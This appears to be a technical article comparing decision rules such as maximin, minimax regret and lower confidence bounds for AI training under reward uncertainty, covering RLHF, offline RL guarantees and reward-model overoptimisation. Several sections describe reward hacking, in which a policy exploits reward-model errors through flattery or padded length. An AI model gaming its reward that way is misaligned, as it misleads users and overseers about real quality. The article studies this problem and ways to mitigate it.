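# Optimism and pessimism as decision rules when an AI system's reward is uncertain

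## The decision problem and the rules proposed for it

Many AI systems choose what to do using a learned estimate of how good each action is. The estimate stands in for something that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a reply helped the person who asked for it. It can be wrong, and sometimes several quite different estimates fit the evidence equally well. A decision rule determines which value to act on in such cases. The system, or the people who train it, can judge each action by a low plausible value (pessimism), a high one (optimism) or the single best estimate (the greedy rule). They can also pick the action whose worst shortfall against the best available choice is smallest (minimax regret).

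Statisticians and economists developed these rules, most of them between 1945 and 1951. Economists still use them to advise planners who must choose a medical treatment or a climate policy on incomplete evidence. AI researchers have adopted them because training a system on human judgements creates much the same problem.

### Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each one. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt $x$, it produces an answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard way of training such a model on human judgements into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers. They then collect comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the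 better of two answers to the same prompt. Next, they use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function $r(x,y)$ that scores any answer to any prompt. Finally, they adjust the policy to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Scores and comparisons need a link, and most developers use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

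$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of comparisons between them, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The fitted scores contain errors, and hard training against them pushes the policy towards answers that score well because of the errors. This is *reward hacking*: a high score without the quality that the score was meant to measure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, mention flattery and padded length as typical results. To limit the damage, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually charge the policy for moving away from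 a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in most cases the fine-tuned model from which this last stage started. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the answers that the new policy produces. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departure. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

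$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by one point, the trained policy makes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference policy as a prior over reasonable responses.

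In experiments for *CARE-RFT* (2026), training with the penalty produced smaller gains on MATH, a set of competition problems, than training without it. The penalty did preserve factual accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Because the penalty uses a logarithm, it grows without limit as the reference probability of a word goes to zero, so training can hardly reach the unusual lines of reasoning where some of the gains lie.

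More important for the choice among decision rules, the KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy but does not measure uncertainty about the score. If two answers have the same reference probability and the same score, the formula treats them identically, even if one score rests on thousands of similar comparisons and the other on almost none. An ordinary reward model can't supply the missing information either, as Hahami and colleagues point out, because it outputs one number per answer. Pessimism and optimism both need a range of plausible values, so developers have to get that range from somewhere else.

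### Three sources of doubt about a reward

The simplest source of uncertainty about the reward is too little data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of comparisons and found that the variance of their scores for each answer ranged from 3 to 14. The *gap* between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied considerably from model to model, so different zero points could not fully explain the disagreement. The paper attributes it to limited data and randomness in training. This uncertainty differs from label noise, where raters disagree about the same pair. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that under the Bradley–Terry assumption, all such noise is in the labels, and the remaining uncertainty about the reward is due to lack of knowledge. More comparisons of the same sort reduce that uncertainty.

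Some questions also cannot be settled by collecting more of the same data, a problem econometricians call *partial identification*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, builds on a distinction the economist Tjalling Koopmans drew in 1949 between statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows without bound, and identification problems, which persist. Manski's basic case is missing outcomes. If raters judge 80 per cent of a chatbot's answers, find 60 per cent of those acceptable, and skip the other 20 per cent for unrecorded reasons, the overall share of acceptable answers lies between 48 per cent (if every skipped answer was bad) and 68 per cent (if every one was good). Ten times as many answers, rated with the same gaps, would leave these *bounds* unchanged. Only better data or an added assumption, such as that raters skipped answers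 at random, can narrow them, and a conclusion that relies on an assumption is no more credible than the assumption itself.

Even unlimited data may not determine a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues which reward functions remain indistinguishable under various kinds of data. For example, if an expert would behave identically under two reward functions, no number of demonstrations by that expert will distinguish them. Often this ambiguity does no harm. Adding 100 points to every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the choices the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, because the formula uses only differences in reward, but it doesn't change the ranking of answers either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows more generally that comparisons by a human who sees everything,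 and whose errors follow the standard model, may not determine the reward function but do determine the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues propose testing whether all the rewards compatible with the data give the same answer in the intended use.

According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most existing methods pick one reward arbitrarily from the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards consistent with the feedback, and treat it as the true one, even when the rewards in the set lead to different decisions. This is like the greedy rule, which acts on the best estimate of the reward, except that the data do not favour the chosen reward over the others in the set.

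The remaining source of doubt is a situation unlike any in the data. The standard illustration comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer writes a reward for a robot that must cross a grid to a target while keeping off the grass. The training grids contain grass, dirt and targets. The test grids also contain lava, which the designer's reward was never meant to cover, though it worked well in training. In practice this differs from partial identification, although lava could be classed that way because no amount of lava-free data reveals its value. Someone who knows that a fifth of the ratings are missing can calculate bounds, whereas in the harder versions of the lava experiment the robot has no ready indicator that lava is a separate kind of terrain. Manski acknowledges that decision theory starts from a complete list of the possible states of the world and does not try to handle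 unlisted ones. All the rules that follow share this limit, because they are ways of acting within a range and offer no protection if the truth lies outside it.

### The rules

The decision problem consists of a set $C$ of actions, a set $S$ of possible states of the world, and a function $w(c,s)$ that gives the value of action $c$ in state $s$. Decision theorists agree that an action should be ruled out if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. They disagree about how to choose among the remaining actions.

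An AI system might have to choose between a *fallback*, an action with known and acceptable results that is certain to be worth 0, and a new action worth something between −4 and +6. For example, a coding agent might either leave a working configuration alone or install an untested change. Neither option is better in every state, so the system needs a rule for choosing.

Maximising *expected value* requires a probability distribution $\pi$ over the states (the usual symbol, unconnected with the policy above):

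$$\max_{c \in C} \int w(c,s)\, d\pi(s).$$

Manski traces the recommendation to the 1700s. If the new action's reward is either +6 or −4, the two ends of the range, with equal probability, its expected value is $\tfrac12(6) + \tfrac12(-4) = +1$. This is greater than 0, so the system takes the action. It would do the same for any probability of +6 above 0.4. The greedy rule leads to the same choice if the best estimate is the mean of the distribution.

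*Maximin* needs no probabilities:

$$\max_{c \in C}\, \min_{s \in S}\, w(c,s).$$

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in work published in 1945 and 1950, for decision makers who have no prior distribution to rely on, and justified it by treating nature as an opponent in a game. The worst value is −4 for the new action and 0 for the fallback, so maximin selects the fallback. It would do the same if the new action's possible values ranged from −0.01 to +600. Leonard Savage, another founder of the field, called Wald's criterion "ultrapessimistic", as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts. A later result in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) supports Savage's description. It shows that in a broad class of choices between a new policy and the status quo, where the data cannot settle which is better,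 maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data turn out to be. AI researchers who recommend pessimism generally mean a milder rule that replaces the worst conceivable value with a lower confidence bound computed from the data.

*Maximax*, the counterpart of maximin, chooses the action with the highest best-case value, $\max_{c} \max_{s} w(c,s)$. It selects the new action because +6 exceeds 0, and would do so however low the worst-case value was. According to *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), maximax is one end of a scale that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. Optimism in AI research is again milder, using an upper confidence bound instead of the best conceivable value.

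Hurwicz's own rule mixes the extremes. Give the best case a weight $h$ between 0 and 1, give the worst case the remainder, and choose

$$\max_{c \in C}\, \Big[\, h \max_{s \in S} w(c,s) + (1-h) \min_{s \in S} w(c,s) \Big].$$

The new action scores $6h - 4(1-h) = 10h - 4$, which is positive when $h$ exceeds 0.4. (Many authors instead use their symbol for the weight on the worst case and call it the pessimism index; the score is then positive when the index is below 0.6.) The figure 0.4 appeared earlier as a probability, but here it is a weight. Evidence about the new action could correct the probability, which is a belief about that action, but it has no bearing on the weight, which expresses how cautious the decision maker wishes to be.

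Hurwicz argued that a decision maker who knows nothing about which state is likelier can ignore every payoff between the best and the worst. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his argument. Under such ignorance, relabelling the states should change nothing, so an option with payoffs (10, 0) is as good as one with payoffs (0, 10). Now split the second state into two that make no difference to either option. The payoffs become (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10), and if redescribing the states should not matter, these options also tie. Relabelling turns (10, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 10), so that option ties with (0, 10, 10) too. An option with payoffs (0, 5, 10) is never worse than the first of these and never better than the second, so it ties with both, and its middle payoff makes no difference. The argument is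 valid, but it depends on total ignorance, because a decision maker with any reason to think one state likelier than another can reject the relabelling step.

*Minimax regret* starts from a different quantity. The *regret* of an action in a given state is what the decision maker loses by comparison with the best action for that state, and the rule keeps the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{c \in C}\, \max_{s \in S}\, \Big[ \max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s) \Big].$$

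Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 in a review of Wald's book, according to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024). If the system uses the fallback and the new action would have been worth +6, the regret is 6. If it takes the new action and the value is −4, the regret is 4. Since 4 is smaller, minimax regret selects the new action if the system must choose one or the other. A system that can divide its cases between the two would have a lower maximum regret if it mixed them. Regret here refers to a single decision, but researchers who study systems that learn over many rounds also use the word for the total lost over all rounds.

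In this example, minimax regret agrees with expected value at equal odds and with Hurwicz's rule at $h = \tfrac12$. When there are two options, and knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of the other, Manski's condition for minimax regret without mixing reduces to comparing the midpoints of the two ranges. Here the midpoints are +1 and 0. With more options the rules can disagree, as in an investment problem from *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018). The columns numbered 1 to 3 are economic scenarios.

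| Stock | 1 | 2 | 3 | Worst | Best | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 37 | 28.3 | 71 |
| B | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 70 | 40.3 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 33.7 | 45 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | 76 | 41.0 | 27 |

Every stock is the right choice under some respectable rule. Maximin selects A, minimax regret selects B, and maximax selects C. Stock D has the best average, and it also scores highest under Hurwicz's rule with equal weights, with 49 against 48.5 for the runner-up.

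Denœux uses the same table to show weaknesses in two of the rules. The result of assuming equal odds depends on how the states are listed. If scenario 1 is divided into a version with life on Mars and a version without, and all four resulting states get the same probability, the best average moves from D to B, though nothing relevant to the investment has changed. The result of minimax regret depends on which options are available. Adding a stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 switches the choice from B to D, even though the new stock is not chosen, because it raises the best payoff in scenario 2, against which regret is measured. Neither weakness appears in the choice between 0 and the range from −4 to +6, but an AI system usually has many more than two options.

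### Three moments of choice

An AI system's decision rule can apply to at least three choices. Developers choose which actions or answers to try out and get rated, and which policy to keep when training ends. The deployed system, or the software around it, chooses what to do with a particular request. Economists make a similar separation. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) treats the plan for collecting data, the estimator and the rule that ranks the policies as distinct parts of a research design.

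The same action has different payoffs at these moments. When a rater looks at the untested change in a sandbox, nobody suffers the −4, and if the change turns out to be worth +6, the system can keep benefiting from it. That favours optimism while feedback is coming in. In *offline* learning, unlike *online* learning, the dataset is closed, so no further rating will expose an overestimate before the policy goes into use.

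Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, built a method in which the difference between the two settings comes down to a sign. They fit the reward function to the comparisons in the usual way, by minimising a measure of misfit $\ell(r)$, but add a term for $J^\star(r)$, the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward:

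$$\min_r\; \big\{\, \ell(r) - \text{sign} \cdot \alpha \cdot J^\star(r) \,\big\}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

When the sign is +1, for online learning, the fit leans towards reward functions under which very good answers exist, and the policy searches for those answers. When the sign is −1, for offline learning, the fit leans the other way. Adding 100 points to every answer leaves the misfit unchanged but raises $J^\star$ by 100, so an optimistic fit could inflate the scores without limit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward over a fixed distribution of answers to be zero.

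Caution can also be applied after training. In *best-of-N sampling*, the deployed system generates N answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This is the greedy rule applied to one request at a time. As N grows, the true quality of the returned answer first rises and then falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer whose score is badly inflated. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes ranking the answers pessimistically, so that unfamiliar ones with uncertain scores rank lower. This requires no change to the policy that generates the answers.

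A guarantee obtained at one stage may not hold at another. Opocher stresses that the usual worst-case guarantees apply to a procedure, averaged over the samples it might have received, and not to the particular recommendation it produces. A policy that does well on average can still choose an action worth −4, and only a rule that operates in deployment can consider the current request.

A developer could therefore use an optimistic rule to choose what to send to raters, train the policy on lower confidence bounds, and have the deployed system use its fallback whenever the plausible range for a request extends below zero. But these choices constrain one another. If the rule for gathering feedback is maximin, raters never see the new action, and its range stays at −4 to +6. If training has made the new action very improbable, best-of-N sampling will rarely produce it, so an optimistic rule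 in deployment will rarely be able to select it.

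## The case for pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

The mathematical support for pessimism is strongest in offline learning, and it starts from a selection effect. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three alternatives are all truly worth 0. An analyst's estimate of each is right on average, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the alternative the analyst picks is still worth 0.

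The disappointment shrinks slowly as the alternatives become easier to tell apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst finds the best alternative 73 per cent of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had understated the disappointment because of a simulation error.

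A choice can fall short of its estimate without being a bad choice, as in the first example, where every option was equally good. If all the estimates have errors of the same typical size, subtracting the same safety margin from each leaves their order unchanged, so a pessimistic rule picks the same option as the greedy rule. The selection effect gives pessimism an advantage when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the noisy ones are the most likely to rank highest by luck.

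Suppose raters approved 240 of 400 answers of type A and 3 of 4 answers of type B. A simple margin for an average of $n$ observations is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

| Action | Observations | Mean | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The greedy rule takes B because 0.75 exceeds 0.60. The optimistic rule also takes B, even with its upper bound capped at 1, the highest possible approval rate. The pessimistic rule takes A. The case for A is that four observations are very little evidence. If raters approve only half of B's answers, B will still get at least three approvals out of four about 31 per cent of the time. A language model can produce far more than ten types of answer, but even with ten like B, each with a true rate of one half and four observations, the chance that at least one looks better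 than A is about 98 per cent.

Pessimism can also be wrong here. If B's true rate is 0.75, choosing A gives up an average of 0.15 per use, and a system that never chooses B gets no new data on B to correct the mistake.

Smith and Winkler recommend a different remedy, adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods. An analyst who starts with a prior belief worth ten observations averaging 0.5 would revise A to 0.598 and B to 0.571, and would choose A because its expected value is higher. This method needs a trustworthy prior, because the analyst would choose B if the same prior were worth fewer than about six observations. A confidence bound needs no prior, which is much of its appeal to people who work with complicated models.

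### Why one well-covered policy is enough

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ its estimated value. Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate. The *suboptimality* of $\hat\pi$ is the value lost by using it instead of $\pi^\star$, which is its regret for a single choice. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, give a short derivation of the central guarantee. They add and subtract the two estimates, which splits the loss into three terms:

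$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^\star) - \hat V(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^\star) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle term cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate of all. The last term is the amount by which the chosen policy's estimate is too high, which is the disappointment in the optimizer's curse. Now suppose that $\hat V$ is a valid lower bound, so that $\hat V(\pi) \le V(\pi)$ for every policy. Then the last term cannot be positive either, and dropping both leaves

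$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi^\star) - \hat V(\pi^\star).$$

The loss is at most the estimation error on the best policy. Errors on the other policies don't affect this limit, however large they are, because a valid lower bound never overestimates a policy's value.

If the lower bound is an estimate minus a margin $b$, and the estimate is within $b$ of the truth, the right-hand side is at most $2b(\pi^\star)$. In the example, if A is the best action and both margins hold, pessimism loses at most 0.10, no matter how little is known about B.

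The greedy rule has no such guarantee, because its estimates are sometimes too high and the last term remains. The policy in that term depends partly on chance, so a guarantee needs accurate estimates for every policy the rule might choose. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option is not underestimated, but a single large overestimate can lead to a very bad choice. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) expresses this asymmetry in a general bound.

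They also bound the loss for rules between these two, which subtract a fraction $\alpha$ of the full margin. The bound is $1+\alpha$ times the uncertainty about a good policy plus $1-\alpha$ times the largest uncertainty about any policy. If these uncertainties are 0.05 and 0.5, the margins for A and B, the bound is 0.55 for the greedy rule ($\alpha = 0$) and 0.10 for full pessimism ($\alpha = 1$). But if the uncertainty about the good policy is also 0.5, the bound is 1.0 for every value of $\alpha$. Pessimism's advantage therefore depends on knowing more about a good policy than about the alternatives.

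Guarantees for pessimistic methods require the dataset to represent what one good policy would do, which researchers call single-policy coverage. Developers can often meet this condition. Logs of competent coding agents, for example, roughly satisfy it. Guarantees for greedy methods usually require uniform coverage, meaning data on every action in every situation, including bad actions such as deleting a database.

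A worst-case bound doesn't establish how badly the greedy rule does in practice, but Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic problems come close to the worst case. Policies vastly outnumber observations, so the greedy rule will badly overestimate some of them, and because good policies are rare, it will probably pick a bad one. They note that researchers have often observed overestimation on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, usually alongside poor performance. The step from "some policy is badly overestimated" to "the chosen policy is bad" is plausible, but it assumes that good policies are rare and could fail when most of the available policies are decent.

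### Lower confidence bounds in theory

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, work out how much data pessimism needs. For single decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm ranks each action $a$ by

$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average observed reward, $n(a)$ is the number of observations, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. An action with no observations gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. For two actions and a 5 per cent chance of error, the margin is about $1.48/\sqrt{n}$. That is wider than the one in the example, and the lower bounds become 0.53 for A and 0.01 for B. Pessimism still takes A.

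The number $C^\star$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, between how often the two occur together under the best policy and how often they do in the data. For a single decision, it is 1 divided by the best action's share of the dataset. If the best action supplies half the data, $C^\star = 2$, and if it supplies 1 per cent, $C^\star = 100$. With $N$ observations, the expected loss of the pessimistic rule is at most about $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a single decision, $N/C^\star$ is roughly the number of times the best action appears, so the bound shrinks as the data include that action more often. The same reasoning applies to any other well-covered action, so the pessimistic choice does nearly as well as the best of these even when the data don't include the best action overall.

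Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset of 500 or more observations, there is a problem in which the best action supplies over 90 per cent of the data and the greedy rule still loses nearly 0.3 on average. A construction by Li, Ma and Srebro shows how the greedy rule can fail. The best action always gives a reward of 0.99 and supplies half the data. The other actions give 0 or 1 with equal odds, and each is about half as common in the data as the one before it. For any dataset size up to a limit, some action is expected to appear about once. That action has at least a 10 per cent chance of appearing exactly once, and when it does, half the time its single reward is 1, so the greedy rule prefers it to the best action. The limit is 2 to the power of the number of actions, so with 30 actions the problem lasts until the dataset has about a billion observations.

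These results compare the rules only on problems where the data represent the best action well. Over all problems, the greedy and optimistic rules have the same worst-case rate as pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues also found that when the best action supplies more than half of the data, ignoring the rewards and copying the most common action works better than their pessimistic rule. The expected loss from copying falls exponentially as the dataset size $N$ grows, while their upper bound on the loss from pessimism falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Copying fails completely once the best action supplies less than half of the data. No single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. A very large penalty turns the pessimistic rule into copying, and a very small one turns it into the greedy rule.

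The conflict disappears when there are at least two situations, as with a language model that answers many prompts. The pessimistic rule then achieves the best possible rate at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors, even when $C^\star$ is unknown.

Many tasks consist of a series of decisions, and a policy can reach a thinly sampled situation several steps after a well-supported first move. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, deal with this by working backwards from the last step. At each step their algorithm estimates an action's immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ for uncertainty, takes the best result and carries it back to the previous step. A promising first move therefore gets a low score if the steps after it rest on little data. If the penalties are valid everywhere at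 once, the loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the average is over the situations $s_h$ and actions $a_h$ that the best policy would encounter. This is the same $2b(\pi^\star)$ as before, added up along the best policy's path.

Jin and colleagues call the dangerous term *spurious correlation*. The errors in a policy's estimated value would average out to zero if someone chose the policy without looking at the data, but not when the same dataset produces both the errors and the choice. Pessimism removes this term and leaves *intrinsic uncertainty*, their name for the shortage of evidence about the best policy. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they prove that no algorithm can do much better, and that the remaining gap depends only on the number of features and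 steps.

### The same failure with human comparisons

Reward models are usually fitted to comparisons by maximum likelihood. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate can produce a bad policy even when it is a good estimate of the reward. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known vector of features of answer $a$ to prompt $s$ and $\theta$ is the vector of unknown weights. In a language model, the features could be the activations just before the last layer.

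Their counterexample has one prompt, four possible answers and true weights of $-1$, $0.1$ and $0.9$.

| Answer | Features | Reward in terms of the weights | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | $\theta_1$ | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | $\theta_2$ | 0.1 |

The dataset has $n$ comparisons, all between $a_1$ and $a_2$ except one between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ give information only about $\theta_2$, because those two answers differ only in the second feature. Everything known about $\theta_1$ comes from the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the worse answer $a_2$ wins that comparison about 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the best-fitting value of $\theta_1$ is positive, although the true value is −1. Then $a_1$ appears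 better than $a_4$ and $a_2$ better than $a_3$, so the greedy policy chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 point. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, however many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ are added.

The pessimistic version starts from the same fit and builds a *confidence set* $\Theta$, which contains all the weights that the comparisons leave plausible. It is narrow in directions where the data are plentiful and wide where they are scarce. The algorithm then chooses the policy whose worst value over the set is highest:

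$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\theta^\top\big(\phi(s,\pi(s)) - v\big)\big].$$

The vector $v$ is a baseline, which is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the counterexample it can be zero. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the poorly known $\theta_1$, so their worst-case values are very low. The value of $a_3$ is 0 for any weights. The value of $a_4$ depends only on $\theta_2$, and the uncertainty about it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A rough calculation, with a margin of two standard errors, suggests that the lower bound for $a_4$ becomes positive after about 1,600 comparisons. Until then the pessimistic policy would choose $a_3$ and lose 0.1, and afterwards it would choose $a_4$ and lose nothing.

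No rater saw $a_4$, and the data cover it only because we assume that the second feature adds the same amount to any answer. Coverage here means that the data cover the features that matter to a good answer, even if they don't include the answer itself. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the features. When the reward is not linear, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes an extra error term that does not vanish as the data grow, and they leave open whether it can be removed.

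The exact method is impractical for large neural networks, so developers use substitutes such as disagreement between several reward models. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that their analysis gives a reason for the KL penalty, since the penalty keeps the policy close to what the data cover. Buckman and colleagues similarly conclude that methods that penalise distance from the policy that collected the data behave like pessimistic methods that use distance as a crude measure of uncertainty. Even with unlimited data, such a method may never reach the best policy, because the penalty stays the same when the uncertainty has gone.

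### Good results from the wrong reward

The theorems assume that the rewards in the dataset are noisy but right on average. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the rewards are completely wrong. They replaced the reward in standard datasets of simulated robots with zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, some provably pessimistic and some not.

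Many of the agents performed well. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot must move forward as fast as possible without falling over. A pessimistic algorithm called ATAC, trained on the wrong rewards, often did better than both the policy that had collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. In a few cases it did better than when trained on the true reward. In several tasks where a robot arm must push or insert an object, the two provably pessimistic algorithms also beat imitation when trained without the correct reward.

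Li, Misra and colleagues explain this by a combination of pessimism and the way people collect data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximizing the given reward while staying, over the long run, within the situations and actions in the dataset. They call the tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*. If the reward is zero everywhere, only the constraint affects what the learner does. In most of the hopper data, a recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time has to keep the robot upright. The longer recordings also have higher scores.

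A small grid world shows how pessimism and the dataset can together produce good behavior even when the reward is wrong. The agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touched lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner treats whatever follows the end of a short recording as the worst possible outcome, so it prefers paths that continue, which lead to the key. Training with each of three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy. Imitation failed because it copied the common actions regardless of where they led.

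The failures support this explanation. In a third locomotion task, halfcheetah, every recording has the same length, so length doesn't indicate quality. Agents trained on wrong rewards there usually did no better than imitation. On a halfcheetah dataset that mixed good and mediocre behaviour, performance fell as the reward became more wrong. Wrong rewards also gave worse results on hopper data from many different policies. The choice of reward mattered more with broader data because agents had more ways to stay within the data without doing the task well.

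The positive results come with two caveats. Before training on wrong rewards, the experimenters removed the transitions that ended an episode from the data for hopper and a similar walking task. This probably helped, since a fall then led outside the data instead of to a recorded ending. The effect also varied by algorithm. CQL, a widely used method that deliberately lowers its value estimates, failed almost completely on the walking task with wrong rewards.

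The study leaves the guarantee for pessimism intact, but it makes good benchmark scores harder to interpret. An offline learner can score well because it made good use of the reward, or because the data contained mostly sensible behaviour and the learner stayed close to it. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They also propose a score for how much the data alone help, which divides the best achievable return by the gap between it and the worst return under the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the score is 5, and the learner can achieve most of the performance without a correct reward. If the worst is 0, the score is 1. They warn that when the data lean towards behaviour the user does not want, a pessimistic learner may go wrong even with the correct reward.

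For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the zero-reward control requires no extra training, because the best policy when the reward is zero everywhere is the reference policy itself. A developer can therefore credit the reward model with at most the improvement over the reference policy. A model that stays close to a good reference policy will give mostly good answers even if its reward model is poor.

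## Pessimism in training and sampling from language models

By 2019, researchers had noticed reward hacking in language models trained on human comparisons. Measuring the effect properly would take a great many human ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train smaller reward models, and a language model was then optimised against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

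Two simple curves describe the gain in gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning respectively,

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty gave no better gold score at any given distance. It worked like stopping the training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

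Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy directly on preference comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

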